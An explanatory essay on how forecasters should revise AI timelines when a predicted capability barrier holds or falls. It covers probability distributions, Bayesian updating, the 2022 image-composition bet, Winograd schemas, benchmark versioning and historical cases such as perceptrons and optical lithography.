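# Updating AI timelines when a predicted capability barrier holds or falls

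## What a predicted capability barrier means for a timeline

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. The level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that matches people across most or all mental work, but it can be narrower, such as AI that can replace a software engineer. Governments, companies and researchers use timelines to decide what to prepare for and how soon. Many forecasters base their timelines on capability barriers, which are obstacles they predict will hold AI back. They pick a skill that present systems lack, such as remembering last week's work, predict that AI will lack it for some years, and conclude that the level they care about is at least that far away. This argument can go wrong in several places, and to repair it, a forecaster has to know which part failed.

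### A timeline is a distribution over dates

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated milestone, called the end milestone. It gives each year a probability and usually leaves some probability for "never". In conversation, people shorten this to "a five-year timeline", which omits most of the information in the distribution.

*Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast to show how much a single predicted year leaves out. Kokotajlo, a leading figure among those who expect advanced AI early, forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year in his distribution is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that the milestone will arrive by the end of that year. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval, which excludes the earliest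 and latest 10% of the probability, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Dismissing his forecast in January 2029 because the milestone had not arrived would therefore be a misreading, since he gave a 73% chance to a later date.

Doubt about an obstacle often raises the probability of late dates, the late tail of the distribution, while hardly moving the median. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, gives an example. It forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's model gave a 70% chance of this by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thought the model was too confident, partly because it might have left out some bottlenecks, and lowered the figures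 to 60% and 80%. His median is still before 2030, but his probability of a date after January 2035 is 20%, roughly double the model's figure of a little over 10%.

Forecasters mostly quote medians, not averages, because the average arrival date is infinite or undefined if there is any chance that AGI never comes, as *What do you mean by a two-year AGI timeline* explains. They can also give dates on the condition that the milestone arrives at all, but the reader then has to multiply by the chance that it arrives to get an overall probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The overall chance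 by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). It reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8), which on a straight line between 2050 and 2065 is in about 2057, seven years after the conditional median. This calculation is rough because the medians need not come from the same people.

A timeline also means little unless the forecaster states which milestone it is for. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave median dates 69 years apart for two milestones that sound alike, with 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

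### What a barrier claim asserts

A barrier claim is a prediction that AI, or a given method of building it, will fail a stated test until at least a stated date. People who make such claims tend not to distinguish between three assertions: that AI fails the test now, that current methods will keep failing it, and that the end milestone cannot come before AI passes it.

A debate about memory contains all three. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems on ten mental abilities drawn from a theory of human intelligence. Each ability counts for 10 points, and a total of 100 is AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning new things and retain them. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja and Hiscott judged that ordinary research and engineering could probably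 supply every missing ability except memory storage, which they also call continual learning. They thought memory storage needed a breakthrough on the scale of the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Their end milestone is a score above 95, and a system that scores zero on memory storage cannot reach it because it can score at most 90.

Khoja and Hiscott don't say how long the memory barrier will hold, so their statement isn't a full barrier claim until someone adds a date. In their milestone forecast, though, Khoja gives a 50% chance of a score above 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Such a score requires more than half the memory points, so Khoja must think AI is at least that likely to have earned that many by each date.

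Of the three assertions, only the claim that the milestone cannot come first ties the barrier to the timeline. The arithmetic is short. For any date, the chance that the milestone has arrived is the sum of two parts:

P(milestone) = P(test passed) × P(milestone, if test passed) + P(test not passed) × P(milestone, if test not passed)

If the milestone cannot come before AI passes the test, the chance of the milestone by any date can be no higher than the chance of a pass by that date. A forecaster who gives AI a 30% chance of passing by 2030 must then give the milestone 30% or less by 2030. If the milestone can come first, that limit no longer applies. Suppose the milestone has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 even if AI still fails the test. That adds 0.7 × 0.2, or 14 percentage points, so the forecast could be as high as 44%.

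A real weakness can therefore persist for years without affecting a timeline. Khoja and Hiscott describe an engineer's experiment with ARC-AGI, a set of visual logic puzzles. The engineer enlarged the puzzles without changing their logic, and the models' performance fell sharply, though a person would hardly notice the difference. Even if models kept struggling with enlarged puzzles until 2040, that would be no reason to change a timeline for automated software engineering unless someone could show that the work depends on the same skill.

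The same missing skill can block one milestone by definition and another only if a disputed argument is right. Hendrycks and colleagues count memory as part of their score, so a system without it cannot reach the full score. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a different milestone, AI capable of automating most cognitive labour. Some experts the institute interviewed thought this impossible without continual learning, but that is an empirical claim and could be false. The institute mentions that models might adapt to a job through larger context windows, which let them take in more information at once without any lasting change to the model. Khoja and Hiscott reply that this is impractical over weeks or months.

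### How a barrier claim can turn out

A capability barrier holds as long as AI fails a given test, and it falls when AI first passes. A claim that the barrier will hold until a certain date is confirmed if AI still fails the test on that date, and disconfirmed if AI passes sooner. For example, the claim that AI will fail a test until at least the end of 2030 is disconfirmed if AI passes in 2029. If AI first passes in 2032, the barrier falls that year, but the claim was already confirmed at the end of 2030.

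A barrier is bypassed when it still stands but no longer delays the end milestone, because developers have found another route. In a small example from 2025, Khoja and Hiscott report that top models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test made of pictures. When given written descriptions of the same problems, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher, above most people. A company that needed such problems solved could have supplied the descriptions and ignored the weakness. In such a case, the barrier claim may well be confirmed on its date even though the timeline that relied on it is wrong. Bypassing is impossible only when passing the test is part of the milestone, as in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues.

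Barriers also differ in what it takes to remove them. A removable obstacle can be overcome by putting more effort, money or scale into existing methods. A lasting limit can't be overcome that way. It may fall soon if someone has the right new idea, or it may never fall. Khoja and Hiscott treat weak hearing and speech as a removable obstacle. They point out that voice models from a startup, Sesame AI, outperformed those of the largest AI companies, which suggests that the large companies had given audio a low priority. They treat memory storage as a lasting limit, although they expect someone to find the missing idea within a few years.

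Past technologies show both patterns. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that passenger aircraft speeds rose quickly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots for practical reasons. DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 because researchers developed new methods. For AI, the choice between the two kinds of barrier can shift a timeline by decades. Sarma and colleagues group expert opinion by the barrier people expect. People who think current designs will suffice with small improvements expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Those who think specific new designs are necessary expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and those who see fundamental limits in today's methods expect it in the 2050s or later. *Understanding AI Trajectories* (Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues)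 finds that much of the progress so far came from more computing power, and that nobody knows how much of the remaining progress will need new research ideas.

Even after a claim about a barrier has been confirmed or refuted, a forecaster can usually give only a probability that the barrier is a lasting limit rather than a removable obstacle. Developers may leave a removable obstacle alone for years because they have no commercial reason to work on it, which confirms the claim that it would hold. A lucky idea may also overcome a lasting limit early.

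### Revising a belief by odds

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise such a probability when new evidence comes in, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a belief of 40% is odds of 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the belief is true than if it is false.

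Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that a barrier is a lasting limit. A developer then trains a model with ten times the computing power of the last one, and it does no better on the test for that barrier. The forecaster thinks this result had a 60% chance of happening if the limit is real and a 30% chance if the barrier is a removable obstacle. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, which raises the odds of a lasting limit from 2:3 to 4:3 and the probability from 40% to 4/7, or about 57%.

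Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 situations like this one, 40 have a real limit, and the larger model fails to improve in 24 of those. The other 60 have a removable obstacle, and the larger model fails to improve in 18 of those. The forecaster is in one of the 42 situations where the model fails to improve, and 24 of those, or 57%, have a real limit.

If the larger model had improved, the same judgements would have lowered the forecaster's belief in a real limit. That result had a 40% chance with a limit and a 70% chance without one, so the odds would have fallen from 2:3 to 8:21, a belief of about 28%. A forecaster who counts a failure as evidence for a limit must also count a success as evidence against it. If no developer tried to improve on the test this year, another year of failure was about equally likely with or without a limit, so the ratio is close to 1 and the belief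 should stay about where it was. When a barrier holds for several years, the forecaster multiplies the odds by a ratio for each year's evidence.

The 57% is a belief about the barrier. It lengthens the timeline only to the extent that the milestone depends on the test.

### Two opposite errors

Bengio and colleagues warn policymakers against underestimating capabilities that emerge quickly and overreacting to advances that may not translate into practical use. Forecasters who reason from barriers face similar pitfalls.

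One error is to keep a forecast after the barrier that supported it has fallen. Suppose someone gave the milestone a 10% chance by 2030 only because they gave AI a 10% chance of passing a certain test by then. If AI passes in 2027, the test no longer limits the forecast, and the 10% needs another justification. There may be one, since the milestone can depend on several skills and the remaining ones may be just as far off. But if the forecaster thinks of the new obstacle only after losing the old one, and the date never moves, the date probably wasn't based on the obstacles. Gilbert + Tobin's *Final report of the IPCC of AI*, a law firm's summary of the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), quotes Bengio on a surprise of this kind. Early results from OpenAI's o3 model showed a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought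 out of reach. A forecaster who admits such a surprise still has to review every date that depended on the old belief.

The opposite error is to assume that every barrier will fall because earlier ones did. Developers tend to clear the easy barriers first, so those that remain are likely to be harder than those that fell. An aircraft engineer in 1960 could have pointed to thirty years of rising speeds, yet airliners today fly no faster than they did then. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes a similar disappointment in AI. Deep learning systems raised hopes but proved brittle, like every earlier generation of AI systems, and made unpredictable errors in situations unlike their training data. Even when a barrier is certain to fall, the date can remain uncertain. A forecaster who is sure that developers will solve continual learning, but cannot tell whether it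 will take them two years or twenty, still has a very wide timeline.

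## Stating a barrier so that later years can test it

A forecaster can use a predicted barrier to update a timeline only if people can agree on whether it held or fell. Vague predictions don't allow that. A critic who wrote in 2022 that image generators cannot combine ideas could have defended the claim in 2025 with one bad picture, and an opponent could have attacked it with one good picture. A forecaster can avoid this by writing the claim down beforehand, in enough detail that someone who disagrees with it would score it as the forecaster would.

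A complete barrier claim states:

1. the task, as a list of exact questions or a rule for producing them
2. the pass mark, as a number
3. the number of tries, and whether one success among them is enough
4. the methods that count, including tools, human help, cost and any special training for the test
5. the date until which AI will fail
6. the judge, preferably someone with no stake in the result
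7. the change in the timeline that each outcome would bring

The two sides of a 2022 bet about image generators agreed on most of these points in advance, but people still argued about the result for three years.

### The bet on image composition

In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was experimenting with DALL-E 2, a new OpenAI system that turned written descriptions into pictures. It usually drew the right objects but often combined them wrongly. Given a description of an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, for instance, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. The missing skill is compositionality, roughly the ability to build a whole out of its parts and the relations between them. In his post *My Bet*, Alexander predicted that larger models would fix such errors, because newer language models had already fixed most of the failures critics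 had found in older ones. A commenter called Vitor thought the errors showed that the system had no internal model of the world. He suspected that solving them was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI.

They bet $100. On 1 June 2025 they would give five prompts to the best image generator then available and have it make ten images for each. The prompts described:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
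- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick
- a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral, holding a red basketball

Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle any disagreement.

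Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, which reports that Google's Imagen met three of the prompts. Another Google model, Parti, met two and met a third only on its eleventh image, one past the limit. Imagen refused to draw people, so Alexander had replaced them with robots. Readers disputed his scoring, and Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings of AI output, asked ten people to judge each image. Nine accepted the best cat picture. They split five to five on the best llama, partly because the bell looked like a globe. Nobody thought the robot in the cathedral looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange. The company counted one clear success, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

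Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, tested newer models in January 2024. He accepted the cat and the farmer from DALL-E 3, but the llama still had no bell on its tail and the raven had no key, so he scored it two out of five. The crowd on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) had put the probability of a win by then at 90%. Late in 2024, the blog post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Google's model four out of five. Alexander gave it three, because he saw no lipstick on the fox.

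The bet ended on schedule. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* shows images that OpenAI's GPT-4o produced on 1 June 2025, which satisfied all five prompts on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted a doubtful basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Vitor also conceded, but complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms, claimed victory, retracted the claim and claimed victory again, all without consulting him. Alexander passed on the complaint in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* and apologised.

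Vitor's barrier claim was therefore disconfirmed, but the judges disagreed widely about when the barrier fell. By Alexander's own scoring it fell after three months, while by Chen's it was still standing after nineteen.

The number of images allowed per prompt mattered as much. Suppose a model draws any of these scenes correctly in one image out of ten, and each try is independent. Its chance of at least one correct image in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and its chance of achieving that on three or more of the five prompts is 77%. With only one image per prompt, its chance of getting three or more right would be under 1%. Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) found a similar effect in practice in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*. They gave DALL-E 2 fourteen difficult prompts and made ten images for each. Five prompts produced at least one fully correct image, and no prompt produced ten.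 DALL-E 2 therefore scored 36% if one correct image was enough and zero if all ten had to be correct, and a casual prediction would not specify which rule applied.

### A test and the ability it stands for

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, objected to the bet from the start. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?* (2022), he argued that five prompts were too few to show anything, that ten tries were too generous, and that reporting the best of several models made a lucky result more likely. He preferred Winoground, a 1,600-item test in which an AI has to match two pictures to two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding plants". The models of the time did little better than chance on it.

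After the final ruling, Marcus accepted in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won the bet, but denied that AI had mastered composition. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on similar pictures. Success on a few prompts is also weak evidence of the general ability. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row.

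Alexander replied that GPT-4o also handled new prompts of about the same difficulty, which memorised answers could not explain. He thought his original post had already answered the rest of the objection. There he had shown GPT-4o failing on a more crowded scene, and compared the failure to that of a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once. He expected the problem to go away when AI could draw in stages and check each stage against the prompt.

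The reply is a good answer on training data. On the larger question, the two men agree that GPT-4o could combine a few objects and relations but lost track when there were many. They disagree about whether it lacked an ability or had a limited amount of it. The bet could not decide this because all five prompts were about equally complicated. A better test would increase the number of parts step by step and compare the AI with people working under the same conditions.

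Marcus ended by predicting that failures like these will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. This prediction is useful because the tester invents the prompts after the developer has finished the model, so nobody can train on them. But "easy" needs a definition. For example, a named tester might get one hour to find six prompts that the model fails and a hired illustrator draws correctly. Without the illustrator, the tester could always win by making the prompts longer.

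Researchers had already met this problem with the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque proposed as a test of common sense. In one question, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too large, and the system must work out what is too large. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer, so grammar alone isn't enough to find it. By 2019, AI systems were scoring about 90%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) concluded that solving such questions does not show common sense. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to develop the challenge. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever techniques for this one narrow task. In 2012 another researcher, Craig Boutilier, asked the challenge's designers whether a system that passed would convince them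 of its intelligence.

Anyone who writes a barrier claim should answer Boutilier's question before the test. A forecaster who would not accept a pass as proof of the ability can still use the test, but should record that a pass will change their timeline only a little.

### Asking for the least impressive impossible feat

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, describes a question that can draw a testable claim out of people who have only a general opinion, whereas a bet needs two people who already disagree about something specific. At a conference, most members of a panel of prominent AI researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked the panel for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two hesitantly answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher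 without breaking them, and the other was confident that no technique would reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas.

Yudkowsky argued that someone who knows what AI will not be able to do within ten years should find it easy to name something it will not be able to do within two. Asking about two years also leads the forecaster to name something close to what AI can already do, so the forecaster soon learns whether the answer was right.

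The expert's two-year Winograd prediction was correct. By Yudkowsky's count it had a year left in 2017, so it expired in 2018. Kocijan and colleagues date the first score of 72.5% to May 2019 and the first of 90.1% to that November, so the barrier fell about a year after the prediction expired. Anyone who took the expert's confidence as a sign that the skill was far away would have been badly wrong.

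Even this answer, which included a number and a time period, didn't specify which questions it covered. Yudkowsky mentions a 2017 paper with scores of up to 70%, but *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first result better than chance to 2018, at 57.1% on the original 285 examples. The two figures most likely come from different sets of questions. The dishwasher answer is even less precise, because it leaves unclear whether a robot that unloads one rack of plastic plates in a laboratory would refute it.

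The 2022 forum post *What's the least impressive thing GPT-4 won't be able to do* asked readers for their answers and predicted, with 90% confidence, that GPT-4 would not play an unfamiliar board game as well as an average person learning the rules at the same time. Giving a probability is better than saying "very confident" because a forecaster who makes many such claims can later check how many of the 90% ones came true.

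### Pairs of easy and hard tasks

Testing a claim about one level of difficulty shows only whether AI has reached that level. In a January 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra instead named an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing each harder one. If those probabilities were right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and about one of the harder ones. Cotra scored all ten in a second post on the blog in August 2026.

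| Area | Easier task (80%) | August score | Harder task (20%) | August score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Pass | Win at Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player | Fail so far |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding with 100 guests | Fail so far, by a wide margin |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Fail so far, but close | Make a ten-minute film that resembles a festival entry | Fail so far |
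| Designing games | Make a crude visual novel with two hours of play | Probable pass | Make a text game or visual novel as good as admired examples | Fail so far |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Pass | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. The scores are consistent with that, but ten results, several of them unclear, can't establish the rate with any precision.

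A pair of tasks is most informative when the two are far apart in difficulty. Cotra thought she had set her video tasks too close together, because most of the difficulty of making a ten-minute film may lie in making four coherent minutes. If so, AI systems will manage both at nearly the same time, and the second result will add little to the first.

Cotra's prediction about a mathematics paper changed meaning after she made it. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and she first thought the prediction had failed. Readers pointed out that she had asked for a whole paper and doubted that AI could explain its results well enough to write one. Cotra replied that she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics, and that AI had beaten the prediction "in spirit". The Slay the Spire task changed too. In January the comparison was with a top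 player, and in August with a top player after 50 hours of practice. AI was well short of that mark, so the change didn't affect the result, but a similar change could decide a close case.

In her January post, Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, but she did not say how the ten results should change that figure. In August she was still thinking it over and didn't want to raise the figure mechanically. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. That is a sound reason for a small revision, but it would be more convincing if she had written it down in January, before she knew the scores.

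### How tests decay

A clear claim can become unclear later if the test changes. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence behind AI forecasts up to August 2026, covering 62 systems and 12 versions of benchmarks (standard AI tests). Costa treats a score as depending on the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompts or software around the model, the computing power it may use, and the judge. Changing anything on this list other than the model can still change the score.

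A prediction can become hard to test when the measure it relies on is replaced by a new version. The research organisation METR publishes a time horizon for each model, which is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR replaced version 1.0 of this measure with version 1.1. Costa compared the seven systems scored on both versions and found a slope of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale. This means that when one system's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times (2^1.206) as long on the new one, though with only seven systems the true figure could be between 2.0 and 2.6. At the estimated slope, a forecaster could not convert an old prediction to the new version by adding a fixed amount on the logarithmic scale. Costa estimates that METR would need about 31 systems with both scores, under the same conditions,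 to detect a 10% departure from such a simple shift.

Scoring rules can also change. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) introduced a new way to score Winoground, the test that Marcus had recommended. The new method raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 69.75 to 91.38, above the estimated human score of 85.5. A claim that AI would stay below human level on Winoground would therefore have held under the old method but failed under the new one, with the same model. Estimates of the human score also differ, since Marcus had put it at 90%. A pass mark should therefore be stated as a number, along with the scoring method.

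A test also stops measuring progress when AI systems score close to its maximum, which researchers call saturation. Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she noted that METR would need new tasks to measure even that accurately. Replacement questions can be slow to write; Davis wrote about three Winograd schemas an hour. In 2015 he wrote 60 that he never published, and a reserve like that gives later testers questions that no developer can have trained on.

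Finally, many claims can depend on a single tester. In Costa's audit, 52 of the 71 substantive measurements came from METR's time horizon programme. If METR changed its method again, every forecast that relied on those figures would be affected. A careful forecaster names the version of the test, keeps a copy of the questions and rules, and states in advance which test will replace it if the publisher revises or withdraws it.

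### Rewriting a vague claim

No result can refute the claim that "AI does not understand", because someone who believes it can always say that a successful answer involved no real understanding. In 2014, Marcus proposed a challenge that is easier to test, which was to build a program that could watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it, such as why a character considered a particular crime. In a 2025 comment on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that nobody had met it. Some readers thought existing systems already could, at least from a transcript. Another pointed out that a model could answer questions about a famous series by repeating what fans had written online. The challenge doesn't specify whether transcripts are allowed, whether the programme must be new, or how many answers must be right.

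A sceptic could settle those points as follows.

| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Task | Watch 50 unreleased half-hour dramas and answer four questions about each, all on why characters acted as they did |
| Pass mark | At least as many correct answers as the median of 20 adults who watched each drama once |
| Tries | One answer to each question |
| Methods | Any AI system on public sale, using sound and picture; no human help and no training on these dramas; cost no higher than a person's pay for the same work |
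| Date | AI fails every yearly test up to 31 December 2029 |
| Judge | Three named people who mark the answers without knowing which came from AI; the majority decides |
| Timeline | Chance of AI that can do any remote job by the end of 2035: now 40%; 34% if the claim is confirmed; 54% if AI passes |

The sceptic should run the test on current systems before publishing the claim. If one passes, there is no barrier to forecast, and the sceptic has to find a harder test or give up the argument.

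The last row has to agree with the sceptic's confidence in the claim. Suppose the sceptic thinks it 70% likely that the claim will be confirmed. The two future forecasts, weighted by their chances, must then average to the present one:

0.7 × 34% + 0.3 × 54% = 40%

A sceptic who plans to drop to 34% after a failure but stay at 40% after a pass expects to end up at about 36% on average, so their forecast should already be about 36%.

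## Telling a lasting limit from a removable obstacle

The sceptic with the television test estimated a 70% chance that AI would keep failing it until the end of 2029. An estimate like that depends mostly on whether the barrier is a lasting limit or a removable obstacle.

Five checks help distinguish a lasting limit from a removable obstacle. Turning their answers into a probability also requires a record of how past barriers turned out.

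| Check | Answer that favours a lasting limit | Strength of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the limit come from? | A physical law, a theorem or a missing idea | Strong if the law or theorem applies to the test itself; a missing idea may turn up at any time |
| Does the argument cover every route? | It rules out every known way to pass | Strong but rare; an argument about one design says little about others |
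| Are people paid to remove it, and for how long have they tried? | Several well-funded groups have tried different methods for years and got nowhere | Moderate; almost nothing if nobody has tried |
| Do substitutes exist? | Nothing else does the job at a bearable price | Moderate, because people often look for substitutes only when they need them |
| Does performance below the pass mark improve? | Scores stay flat while effort and scale grow | Moderate; weak if the test gives no credit for partial success |

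### Where the limit comes from

A law of physics or a theorem can set a permanent limit, but only on what it describes, and people often conclude far more from a theorem than it proves. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, discuss an argument that the "no free lunch" theorems rule out general intelligence. The theorems imply that no method does better than average across all possible problems. Most of those problems have no pattern and nobody will ever meet them, so an AI could outperform every human in every situation that humans encounter without contradicting the theorems.

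They treat an older argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas in the same way. Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic contains a true statement that the system cannot prove. Lucas thought that humans can see that such statements are true, and concluded that no machine can equal a human mind. The argument assumes that a program on a real computer is more like a perfectly logical system than like a person, who functions despite holding contradictory beliefs.

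A shortage of an input, such as electricity or chips, is weaker evidence of a lasting limit, because supply can grow and users can switch to substitutes. An engineering problem is even weaker evidence, because most engineering problems can be solved with time and money.

Obstacles that need a new idea are the hardest to forecast. Armstrong and Sotala separate predictions that depend on steady work, which they call grind, from those that depend on insight. People forecast steady work fairly well. Video games involve a lot of creative design, but their projected release dates, though often too early, are seldom wildly wrong. For insight, their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. In 2012 a forecaster could say little more than that such an old problem probably wouldn't be solved soon. A proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI, and nobody in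 2012 had a particular reason to predict that year. AGI is harder to forecast because mathematicians at least knew what they were trying to prove, while nobody can say which new idea AGI requires, if it requires one.

Many timelines count only the work. One common argument predicts human-level AI for the year when computers reach the processing speed of the brain. This is sound only if speed is all that is missing, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often leave out that step. (Their paper also reported that experts predict AI no better than amateurs. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that result to a spreadsheet error, which they acknowledge. The distinction between work and insight does not depend on it.)

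The wait for a missing idea may be short. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander estimates it roughly using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for cases where nothing else is known. The median guess under this rule is that a wait will continue for as long as it has already lasted. If the last comparable idea came *a* years ago, the chance that the next one comes within *t* years is *t* / (*a* + *t*). The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is nine years old, so an equally important idea has a 50% chance of arriving within nine years and a 25% chance within three (3/12). Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so an idea of that importance has a 25% chance of arriving within a little over five years.

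These figures are for ideas of a certain importance, but a forecaster needs to know when someone will find an idea that removes one particular barrier. A minor trick might remove a barrier that a great discovery left in place. The rule is still useful as a warning against concluding that a barrier will last for decades just because removing it requires a new idea.

### Whether the argument covers every route

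In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about simple neural networks. The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. It cannot compute "exclusive or", which means giving 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The proof takes a few lines. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ. The perceptron would have to satisfy all of these:

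- both inputs 0, output 0: θ ≥ 0
- only the first input 1, output 1: w₁ > θ
- only the second input 1, output 1: w₂ > θ
- both inputs 1, output 0: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. Minsky and Papert proved broader results of this kind. For example, to tell whether a picture has an odd number of black points, a perceptron needs at least one component that takes every point as input.

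Minsky and Papert's proofs are still correct, but they do not cover networks with trainable layers between the input and output. Two intermediate units are enough to compute "exclusive or". One switches on if at least one input is 1, the other switches on only if both are, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. Minsky and Papert knew about networks with more layers and suspected that studying them would lead nowhere, but they had not proved it. At the time, nobody had a good way to train such networks. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for calculating how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error. Networks trained this way are the basis of modern AI.

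A forecaster in 1969 who asked whether the limit on single-layer perceptrons came from a theorem would have correctly answered yes, and that limit is permanent. Anyone who extended the conclusion to neural networks in general was relying on a hunch.

The history of chip-making contains a similar mistake, this time with a law of physics. Manufacturers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto silicon coated with a light-sensitive chemical. This is optical lithography, and shorter wavelengths of light print finer lines. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, found that experts had been confidently predicting its end since 1977, because visible and ultraviolet light have much longer wavelengths than X-rays or electron beams. The forecasts used a standard formula from optics:

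smallest feature = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k depends on the lens, the chemical and the rest of the process. In the late 1970s, experts took k to be 1, the largest practical aperture to be 0.167 and the shortest usable wavelength to be about 0.24 micrometres. On those assumptions, the smallest possible feature was 0.24 / 0.167, or about 1.44 micrometres.

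The aperture figure had a calculation of its own behind it. A larger lens prints finer lines but has a smaller depth of focus, the distance over which the image stays sharp:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / (numerical aperture)²

With k at 1, dividing the second formula by the first shows that the ratio of depth of focus to feature size is 0.5 / aperture. Chip-makers wanted that ratio to be at least 3, so the aperture could not exceed 0.5 / 3, or about 0.167. The mirrors in the machines of the day could hardly provide a larger aperture either.

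Over the next decade, all of this changed except the physics. Chip-makers learned to work with a ratio of about 1, which allowed an aperture of 0.5 and features of 0.48 micrometres. New machines used glass lenses instead of mirrors, and Nikon and Canon made those lenses larger than experts had thought possible. Better chemicals and tighter process control cut k to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. With k at 0.5, the formula gives 0.24 micrometres, a sixth of the original limit.

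When Henderson wrote, experts had revised their estimate of the limit to about 0.2 micrometres and expected a replacement within three or four years. That forecast failed too. Manufacturers switched to ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 0.193 micrometres, later put water between the lens and the silicon, and printed features of about 0.04 micrometres.

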